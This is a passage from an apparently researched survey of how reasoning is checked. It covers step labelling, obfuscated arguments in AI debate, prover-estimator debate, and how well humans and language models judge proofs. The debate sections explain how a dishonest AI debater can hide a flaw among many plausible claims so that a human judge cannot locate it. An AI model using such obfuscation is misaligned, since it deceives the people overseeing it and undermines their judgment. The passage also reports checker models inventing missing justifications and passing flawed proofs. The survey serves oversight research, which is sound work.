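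Automatic labelling can also make the opposite error and label a wrong step as good. If a model continues from line 2, corrects the mistake and reaches y = 2, a method that counts right answers will label line 2 as good. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore has a model label a step incorrect if a later step corrects a flaw in it. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) gives a separate label to the steps in which the producer reflects on the mistake.

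DeltaBench tags reflection separately from correctness but gives no rule for an error that a later section fixes. Mukherjee and colleagues also have no category for retracted steps. Their links between steps should at least keep a retracted error from affecting later steps that don't rely on it.

In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) instruct their checker to use the fourth rule, which counts a step as correct if a later revision soundly repairs it. A process reward model that scores each step as soon as the producer writes it can't apply this rule, because the revision doesn't exist yet. Guo and colleagues' checker can see the later steps but has to judge each step by what came before.

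The right label depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether to believe y = 2 can ignore line 2, as long as nothing later uses it or its consequence y = 8/3. Someone training a model may still want to discourage the original mistake.

### Removing the detours first

Wu and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by rewriting the reasoning before they check it. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, condenses a long chain into a direct solution of about seven steps, leaving out failed attempts and abandoned assumptions. Their smaller checker, OPV, then looks for the first wrong step in the summary. They trained it on 40,000 solutions labelled by experts who had reference solutions to consult, and tested it on 2,202 more.

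Without reference answers, OPV was correct 83% of the time in judging whether a solution contained an error, compared with 75% for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. OPV located the error exactly, or correctly found none, 72% of the time, compared with 61% for Qwen3-Max-Preview. But every checker in this test read summaries, so the results show the value of the training, not how much the summaries helped.

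Summarising also requires understanding the argument, since the summariser has to decide which lines the conclusion uses. If it drops a line that mattered or silently repairs a mistake, the labels describe the summary instead of the original reasoning. Wu and colleagues first tried the summaries that reasoning models attach to their own answers, but found that these omitted crucial steps. They still used such summaries, to save money, when they ran OPV on a large public dataset. People reviewed 50 flagged solutions and found that two were correct but had summaries that introduced gaps.

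### When the context is cheap to find

Looking up context is easy when a single line supplies it. To confirm that the writer assumed b was even, a checker only has to find the sentence that says so. Confirming that the assumption still holds is harder because no single sentence shows it. The checker has to read everything between the assumption and the current step to make sure the writer hasn't dropped it. Confirming that a letter is new, or that nothing later relies on a retracted line, also requires reading through the argument rather than finding one line.

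A proof checker for a formal language avoids this work by keeping an exact list of the variables and assumptions in force at each point. Writers can do something similar in prose by choosing a new letter for each quantity, restating the current assumptions at the start of each lemma, and deleting what they have withdrawn. This also makes it easier to check an argument block by block. If the writer hasn't done this, someone else has to, and for a chain full of restarts it takes about as much work as following the whole argument.

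Following an argument is still easier than inventing it. A patient reader with good notes can track letters, assumptions and retractions even if they couldn't have come up with the proof. Notes help less with a missing case or with Cauchy's n. The case 3k + 2 appears nowhere in the two-case argument, so the checker has to think of it unprompted, which the producer failed to do.

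## Flawed arguments in which no single step stands out

Mathematicians eventually found the faulty line in Cauchy's proof. But an argument can also be wrong without anyone, however skilled, being able to say which step is at fault. This can happen because small doubts about individual steps add up.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, needs all of them, and each is 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 1,000-step argument to have a 95% chance of being right, each step's chance of error can be at most about one in 20,000.

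Correlated errors can make the result much better or much worse. Each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be right in every row below.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| All the steps are right or wrong together | 99% |
| The errors are independent | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong, and it could equally be any of them | 0% |

So we can conclude almost nothing about the whole argument from knowing that each step is 99% likely to be right. Under the stricter standard of a 0.005% chance of error per step, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is at most 5%, however the errors are related. This is because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, and 1,000 × 0.005% is 5%.

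Formal proofs are close to the first row, because the same kernel checks every step.

Experiments on long tasks have found departures from independence in both directions, though they measure producers rather than checkers. In *R-Horizon* (2025), reasoning models' accuracy on linked problems fell further below the predicted value as the number of problems grew. *h1* (2025) suggests that this happens because keeping track of intermediate values is a separate skill that single problems don't test.

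*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with 19 models working through software tasks. On chains of 20 subtasks, the models' success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks. This may partly reflect the grading, which was based mainly on the end result, so a model could fail a subtask and still pass, which isn't possible in a proof that needs all its steps.

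### One false line among 1,024

The last row of the table may look contrived, but it is easy to construct. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, give a recipe. To argue for a false claim F, pick a statement A that nobody can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. Then assert two lines:

1. A.
2. If A, then F.

Suppose F is known to be false, and nobody knows whether A is true. Line 1 of an argument states A, line 2 states "if A, then F", and together they imply F. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Exactly one line is therefore wrong, but nobody knows which, because the error is in line 2 if A is true and in line 1 if A is false.

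The producer can now defend line 1 with another unsettled statement, B:

- 1a. If B, then A.
- 1b. If 1a is true, then A.

These two lines imply A. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and B determines which. Splitting both lines in the same way gives four lines, of which exactly one is false, so each is 75% likely to be true. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 lines. One is still false, but each is 99.9% likely to be true. A checker who gives every line a probability of 99.9% has judged them all as well as anyone could.

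### The physics debates

Beth Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem while testing debate, a method for supervising AI systems that Christiano had proposed with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. They break their arguments into smaller claims and follow one disputed claim at a time until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, as long as the honest debater can find the weak point in the dishonest one's argument.

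In the tests, people debated physics problems, playing all the parts. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could at first dodge questions or change what they meant by a word. Barnes and Christiano added rules against these tactics, including one that required debaters to answer questions about what their earlier statements meant.

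In one tactic that survived, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough reasonable-sounding false assumptions to support almost anything. They don't need to know where the flaw is. The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

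Honest arguments looked much the same to the judge. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. However, they published examples rather than success rates and hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The experiments are good evidence that the problem arises without anyone planning it, but not good evidence of how often it would arise in debates between AI systems.

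### Why checking a sample doesn't help

Let N be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test can show that N isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a producer claims that N is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges, and, for each range, asserts that it contains no factor of N. Only the assertion about the range containing the smaller prime is false.

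A checker who could search 20 ranges chosen at random would have a 2% chance of finding the false assertion, but in practice even one range is far too large to search. The producer can split the ranges until each is small enough, but then there are too many to search.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to make a debate fail, because the honest side might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. A failure to find the factor would then mean little. They saw nothing comparable that would expose the physics arguments.

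Sampling works much better if an argument fails only when many steps are wrong. If at least 100 of 1,000 steps must be wrong for the argument to fail, checking 20 steps at random would find an error in a failed argument about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust only arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to search for a single flaw.

This is a problem for using step labels to judge whole arguments. A checker who passes every step that is at least 99% likely to be right will pass all 1,000 assertions about N, and each pass is reasonable, yet the conclusion is certainly false. The fact that every step passes is evidence that the argument is sound only if a pass nearly rules out an error in that step.

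Filling gaps or reading more of the text does not solve this problem, because an obfuscated argument may state every necessary claim and the checker may have read all of it. Those methods can expose other flaws. Liouville could name the lemma that Lamé needed, and a reader with good notes can catch a letter that the writer has used twice. With an obfuscated argument, more skill helps only if it lets the checker settle the hard claims directly, which for N means factoring it.

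### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely the claim in question is to be true.
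2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

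The prover gains points if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and loses points if it is wrong. The error is measured against the estimator's next set of probabilities in the early rounds, and against the human judgment at the end. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The number of points at stake grows each round, so an estimator that lies early and tells the truth later loses more than it gained.

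Suppose the prover claims that N is prime and splits the claim into ten subclaims, each covering one range of possible factors. An estimator that knows N isn't prime can report that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for one of them, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, which averages to zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0). Betting that 90% is too high does no better, so a prover that can't locate the flaw gains nothing on average by hiding it.

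Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy a dishonest prover might use, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward for lying close to zero, using computing power comparable to the prover's. The required computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it doesn't show that training will find such an estimator.

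In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as provers and estimators that debated answers to reading-comprehension questions. The estimators' probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate, and the provers often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list the models' size among the likely causes. They didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment is better evidence about the difficulty of training than about obfuscation.

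### The stability condition

An honest prover is guaranteed a minimum reward only if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related. The argument is ρ-stable if the answer to the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is small, a small chance of error in each subclaim leads to only a small chance of error in the main claim.

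Suppose the main claim is "most studies find that this drug works", and two thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. If a random quarter were wrong, each would have a 25% chance of error and the claim would certainly fail, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps fails if even one step is wrong. If the wrong step is equally likely to be any of the 100, each has a 1% chance of error and the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 100, as in the last row of the table.

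The original version of the theorem contained a mistake because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

Without a stable argument, even an honest prover with a correct answer can lose. Such false rejections are safer than false acceptances but make the method much less useful for proofs. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the original version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the method didn't solve the examples that had motivated the problem. Arguments in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step, were "out".

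Barnes was still hopeful, because obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most false claims, and honest debaters may usually be able to find a short, stable argument if they look for independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that nobody yet knows how often stable arguments exist in practice.

Irving added that the estimator must have the prover's knowledge, for example because both are copies of the same model. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The human at the end needs little competence, but only because the estimator, a second AI system, has about as much competence as the prover.

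### When every step is necessary

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of these limits. The first debater says which subclaims are true, and the second either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random, using odds calculated from the argument's structure. In the drug example, the second debater would pick one of the supposedly supporting studies and have at least a 25% chance of exposing a lie, without having to know which studies are wrong. If the first debater instead claimed that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single bad study would reverse the result, and the first debater would lose because the argument is too sensitive to errors.

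This protocol works on each individual question instead of only on average, but Li and colleagues also prove a limit. If a proof depends on 1,000 separate human judgments that must all be right, a checker must obtain at least 900 of them to assess the proof correctly 95% of the time, whether it is sound or contains one hidden error. This limit applies to any debate protocol that uses people's verdicts without access to how they reach them.

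This limit does not apply to formal proofs, because the rules for judging a step are fully explicit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

For claims that only people can judge, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three share a misconception, the majority answer is no more accurate than one person's.

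## How closely checking ability follows solving ability

If checking draws on the same skills as solving, people and models that can't solve a problem should also judge solutions to it poorly. Researchers have tested this by having students judge proofs at the edge of their ability, and by having language models both solve problems and grade one another's answers.

### Students judging proofs

The five-line argument that divided Weber's eight mathematicians came from an earlier study by Selden and Selden (2003), *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*. They interviewed eight American undergraduates a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students first tried to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, and two succeeded. All eight then judged four arguments that earlier students had handed in.

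| Argument | Judged correctly at first (of 8) | Judged correctly at the end (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A valid proof by cases | 5 | 8 |
| A split into odd and even n², full of errors | 4 | 5 |
| A jump from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" | 4 | 6 |
| An argument that assumes n = 3m near the start | 2 | 7 |

At first, the students judged 15 of the 32 cases correctly. Selden and Selden consider this no better than chance, which is a little harsh, because the students said they were unsure in nine cases and were right in 15 of the other 23. After rereading the arguments and answering the interviewer's questions, they got 26 of the 32 right. The interviewer, who also taught their course, never told them which arguments were proofs, but some of the questions drew attention to a weak spot.

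The last argument in the table proves the converse of the theorem, that if n is a multiple of 3 then n² is too. Only the two students who had proved the theorem noticed this. But when the interviewer asked another student where m came from, that student saw that the argument should have started from n² = 3m instead of n = 3m. By the end, at least five students who hadn't been able to prove the theorem had rejected this argument.

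A checker couldn't have found the error by testing examples. In the faulty line, the writer assumes that n = 3m whenever n² is a multiple of 3. This is the theorem itself, so it holds for every example. The checker has to notice that the writer hasn't proved it yet.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. Three of the six arguments had clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these every time, while the students rejected them in 26 of 54 judgments, which is close to chance. The groups hardly differed on the valid proof by cases, which 11 of the 18 students (61%) and 7 of the 12 mathematicians (58%) accepted. This comparison isn't clean, because some of the mathematicians were objecting to how the proof was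 written. Still, the benefit of expertise appeared mainly in rejecting flawed arguments.

One of the flawed arguments was meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. That is true, but the argument relies on the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument. Those eight surely knew enough arithmetic to test the claim, but they first had to suspect that it might be false.

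Inglis and Alcock also tracked the participants' eyes. Both groups spent about the same time reading, but the mathematicians looked from one line to another about 50% more often, mostly between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, they did this especially where a line needed a reason the writer hadn't given. If part of their advantage is a habit of looking for missing reasons, students might learn that habit without becoming much better at finding proofs. The improvement in Selden and Selden's interviews is consistent with this, though neither study tested any training.

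### Fifteen models as producers and checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured solving and checking on a much larger scale. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had each model both produce solutions and check them. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language.

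Each model attempted each problem 64 times. Its share of right answers measured its solving ability, and the average share across models measured how easy the problem was. Each checker then judged up to eight answers per problem from every producer, half of them right where possible, without seeing the answer key. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the key, regardless of its steps, so the study provides less evidence about labels for individual steps.

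Checkers accepted fewer correct answers as the problems got harder. The share of wrong answers they caught did not change consistently with difficulty, but it depended heavily on which model had produced the answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak producer, and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

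Weak producers often contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong, and a checker can see these errors without understanding the problem well. When a strong producer goes wrong, it may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors in the wrong answers, and it found fewer as producers got stronger.

Two other things may have made the fall from 68% to 17% steeper. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, so they may share misconceptions. Also, if the answer key contains a few mistakes, a larger share of the answers marked wrong will actually be right when the producer is strong.

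A checker's usefulness drops quickly as its catch rate falls. Suppose a checker passes 95% of correct answers at both of the catch rates above.

| | Weak producer | Strong producer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before checking | 40% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 68% | 17% |
| Right answers among those passed | 66% | 73% |

The checker improves the weak producer's answers by 26 percentage points and the strong producer's by 3. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with GPT-4o as the checker. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B, but was only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

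When Zhou and colleagues averaged over all the problems, better solvers were better checkers, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship looked quite different when they separated the problems by difficulty.

| Problems | Right answers, averaged over models | How checking changed with solving ability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | Improved steadily, then sharply among models that solved more than about 90% |
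| Medium | 40–50% | Improved steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Hard | 10–30% | Levelled off at about 65% balanced accuracy in mathematics and stayed flat in the other two areas |

On the hard problems, solving ability and checking ability were only weakly linked because the strong checkers did badly too, so the weak link is not evidence that weak checkers work well. Similarly, when strong models produced the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering them with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neither raised the share of right answers by more than about ten percentage points.

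All fifteen models are now old, but Zhou and colleagues found the same effects of difficulty and producer strength in reasoning models and in a much larger Qwen model.

### Checking by solving the problem again

The checkers' written reasoning helps explain why the two abilities are linked. Zhou and colleagues asked them to look for mistakes, but the checkers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the producer's. When their own answer was wrong, they could reject a correct one. In a model's review of the false rejections on hard problems, 39.1% contained a mistake of this kind, so such mistakes don't explain most of them.

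A checker that only compared a proposed answer with its own would need all the competence of a solver. If it could solve 30% of a set of problems, it would accept only about 30% of the correct answers. It would also reject most wrong answers, because two wrong answers to an open question seldom agree, but often without identifying the error. This may partly explain why the catch rate didn't fall steadily as problems got harder. The checker would accept a wrong answer mainly when it had made the same mistake as the producer.

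Comparing final answers doesn't help much when the task is to label individual steps. A proof has no final number to compare, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no steps in common.

A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a checker can judge the specific problems it can't solve. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that a model's performance as a judge depends significantly on whether it can answer the question itself. This is a serious problem for relying on less competent checkers, who are needed most on the questions they can't answer.

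### The Hard2Verify labels

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues tested checkers on individual steps. They took 80 recent problems from olympiads and similar competitions and collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the leading models of 2025. Human annotators, most with graduate training, labelled 1,860 steps and found 1,080 (58%) correct. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper support or relied on an earlier wrong step.

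The labelling, including several rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. As with PRM800K, the annotators had help, in this case from the official solutions.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers, without giving them the official solutions. The table shows five of them. The two rates for each model follow from the averages the paper reports.

| Checker | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | All steps labelled correctly |
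|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 61% |
| *Passes everything* | 100% | 0% | 58% |

All five models passed nearly all the correct steps, so they differed almost entirely in their catch rate. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B rejected so few steps that they were barely better than a checker that passes everything. The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard mathematics problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require a certain level of solving ability.

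Some of the leniency may reflect disposition rather than skill, since *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* reports that adjusting a small Qwen model's internal activity made it score higher than a larger one on this test.

gpt-oss-120B also checked better when it reasoned at length instead of briefly. Its score rose from 61 to 75 on a scale that combines the catch rate and the pass rate for correct work. Taking a majority vote over many brief judgments barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Pandit and colleagues suspect that careful thought about each step helps more than repeated quick readings. Longer reasoning generally makes these models better solvers too, so the result doesn't separate checking ability from solving ability.

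Specialised training was no substitute. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37 on Hard2Verify.

Pandit and colleagues describe two proofs on which the human graders disagreed with ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they were equal at one point. For example, x² and x are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without mentioning the unsupported generalisation.

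In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a proof by cases and left one out. The graders noted the missing case and also objected that the proof invoked a theorem without giving the estimate needed to apply it. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step too. A more lenient grader might have excused the missing estimate, but not the missing case.

### The score of a checker that passes everything

Pandit and colleagues also used Hard2Verify to test whether checking is easier than solving. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own solutions. For each problem, the researchers compared the share of steps the model had written correctly (its solve rate) with the share it labelled correctly. The share labelled correctly was higher on all but a few problems. They suggested that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the best producers.

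This comparison uses plain accuracy, which again flatters a checker that passes everything. Such a checker scores exactly the solve rate.

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 steps right. A checker that accepts 95% of the right steps and catches only 30% of the wrong ones judges 57 right steps and 12 wrong steps correctly, for a score of 69%. Checking appears to beat solving by nine points, even though the checker missed 28 of the 40 errors.

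In general, if s is the solve rate, p is the pass rate for correct steps and c is the catch rate, then

score = s × p + (1 − s) × c.

The score is higher than s whenever the checker catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones:

(1 − s) × c > s × (1 − p).

If 60% of steps are right and the checker accepts 95% of those, its accuracy exceeds the solve rate as long as it catches more than 7.5% of the wrong steps. If fewer than half of the steps are right, judging them by coin toss also exceeds the solve rate, because a coin toss is right 50% of the time on average.

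The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of solving. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half of its steps correctly but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. The annotators marked every step that relied on a mistake as wrong, so one early mistake can make many later steps count as wrong.

This comparison, like the generation-verification gap, is about models checking their own work. The catch rates for different producers are more relevant to whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught Sonnet 4's errors at the highest rate, and Sonnet 4 was the weakest producer of the three. Sonnet 4 largely failed to catch the stronger models' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest catch rate on its own solutions. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that errors get harder to catch as the producer gets stronger.

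### Newer models on the same steps

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Hard2Verify test with models from 2026. It scored them by the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the pass rate for correct steps, which is low if either rate is low. With the original instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than the 85.8 that Pandit and colleagues had reported for GPT-5. However, part of the remaining disagreement with the human labels could come from mistakes or debatable strictness in those labels.

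Most of the experiments used new instructions, which asked for a list of specific defects.

| Checker | Score with the new instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the 83.1 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in the original study, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Under the new instructions, any step that the checker doesn't list counts as passed, so a checker that lists only the original mistake loses points for every later step that relies on it. The change lowered GPT-5.4's score by 1.4 points, but it may have lowered other models' scores more.

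Wang and colleagues also combined three copies of gpt-oss-120B, which scored lower on its own than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each copy listed defects separately, and then either the copies debated the defects or another model call merged the lists. The combined copies beat those three models by up to 12 points. So a single reading can miss many errors that the same model can find, and a model's checking score depends on the procedure as well as on its ability to solve problems.

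*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sets a stricter test, on proofs in more advanced mathematics. Its main score requires a checker to agree with experts on whether the proof is valid, where any error is, and why it is an error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, at 65.1, and most other leading models scored between 60 and 65. According to the paper, this suggests that stronger general reasoning doesn't necessarily bring better checking. Scores based on the verdict alone were substantially higher, so checkers sometimes reached the right verdict without correctly locating or explaining the error.

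Both papers appeared before the strongest models of late 2026, which are much better at proving theorems than earlier models. The papers' results therefore don't show whether checking has improved as much.

### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

A checker can also sense that something is wrong without being able to explain it. Most of Selden and Selden's students eventually rejected the argument for the converse, but only two said what it actually proved.

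Language models have shown a similar gap. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. The critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries written by models. People also noticed 45% of deliberately planted flaws with the critiques, up from 27% without them. But the models were better at telling whether their own answers were flawed than at describing the flaws, and this gap didn't seem to shrink in larger models.

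Those models are long out of date, and summaries are fairly easy for people to judge. The distinction between detecting an error and explaining it still matters for Christiano's proposal that a strong system find errors and a weak checker confirm them, because the checker can't confirm an error that the system detects but doesn't explain.

Explanations can also help the producer. In another *Reasoning Jury* experiment, Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 attempts at competition problems in which the jury had found defects. The model got 71.2% right when it was told only which steps were at fault, and 76.2% when it was also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

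Checking ability can far exceed solving ability when the checker has written rules for what to look for. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked four models what follows from short medical statements. Without guidance, models tend to make predictable mistakes on such questions, such as concluding that a treatment worked because the patient improved afterwards. When Jullien and colleagues gave the models explicit rules, such as that a causal claim needs a comparison, the models acting as checkers caught violations almost every time.

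The test had only 80 questions, all built from templates, and the rules addressed the mistakes the templates were designed to provoke. As with an answer key, much of the competence came from the people who wrote the rules.

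## Weaker models as checkers of stronger ones

A weak checker may miss an error because it lacks the skill to see it, or because it has the skill and doesn't use it. Changing the instructions while keeping the same model can distinguish these cases. If the model then catches the error, it probably had the skill already. Improving the instructions takes little effort, while adding skill usually requires a stronger model.

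### Six models on olympiad proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with four smaller open ones (gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B). The models judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems from three expert-graded collections, without seeing reference solutions.

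Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed more in consistency, the share of proofs on which a model gave the same verdict in three separate runs. The smaller models were less consistent by up to about 25 percentage points. Unless it is guessing, a model that catches an error in one run and misses it in the next can evidently find it some of the time.

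The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, they did so 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

Naik and colleagues read these false acceptances and found two common patterns. Sometimes the checker repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it. In one case, the producer combined inequalities invalidly, and gpt-oss-120B accepted the combination without checking it. At other times, the checker invented a justification that the proof lacked. When one producer left a case analysis incomplete, gpt-oss-120B made up the missing argument and passed the proof.

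### Twelve prompts and a vote

Naik and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help, using 140 flawed proofs and 60 correct ones. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof, working from a reference solution and a grading guide. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote and revised a set of prompts, aiming for each error to be one that at least one prompt would help gpt-oss-120B find.

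The resulting 12 prompts together caught all but 3 of the 140 errors (all but 5, according to the paper's introduction). One prompt tells the checker to test every stated lemma on small examples. Another tells it to list the premises of each inference. A third tells it to repair the proof and to reject the proof if it needed repairing, so that the checker's habit of inventing missing arguments helps detect gaps. No single prompt caught nearly as many errors as the full set. The strictest one, which tells the checker to assume that the proof is wrong, caught only 108.

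However, catching an error with at least one of 12 prompts is an easy test to pass, because some of the prompts also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them. Requiring a proof to satisfy all 12 prompts would reject even more correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues therefore had Claude Code search again, this time for a voting rule that would also accept correct proofs. The final version calls the model 12 times, running a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On ProofBench, one of the three collections, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt 12 times did less well, and merging all the prompts into one did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

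Naik and colleagues conclude that checking proofs doesn't require leading models. That is fair for balanced accuracy, but less so for catching errors. On another of the collections, gpt-oss-120B with the voting rule still accepted 14% of the flawed proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about the same share, but GPT-5.2 accepted only 5%.

The experiment also depended on outside competence. Claude Code found the prompts by trial and error, and it could tell which attempts had worked only because GPT-5 Mini had used reference solutions to describe the errors. The researchers inspected 15 of the 140 descriptions. The prompts are general and helped models and problem collections that the search hadn't used, so people can reuse them where no reference solutions exist. But all the problems were of olympiad type, so the results don't show that a small model has unused skill in a research field where it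 may not know the relevant theorems.

### Why a strict prompt rejects sound proofs

One of the three original prompts tells the checker to evaluate the proof strictly, step by step. With this prompt, most models passed almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected so many correct ones that their balanced accuracy fell (by 27.3 points for GPT-5.2). Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker working this way may overlook the proof's overall structure, which can resolve an apparent inconsistency in a single step.

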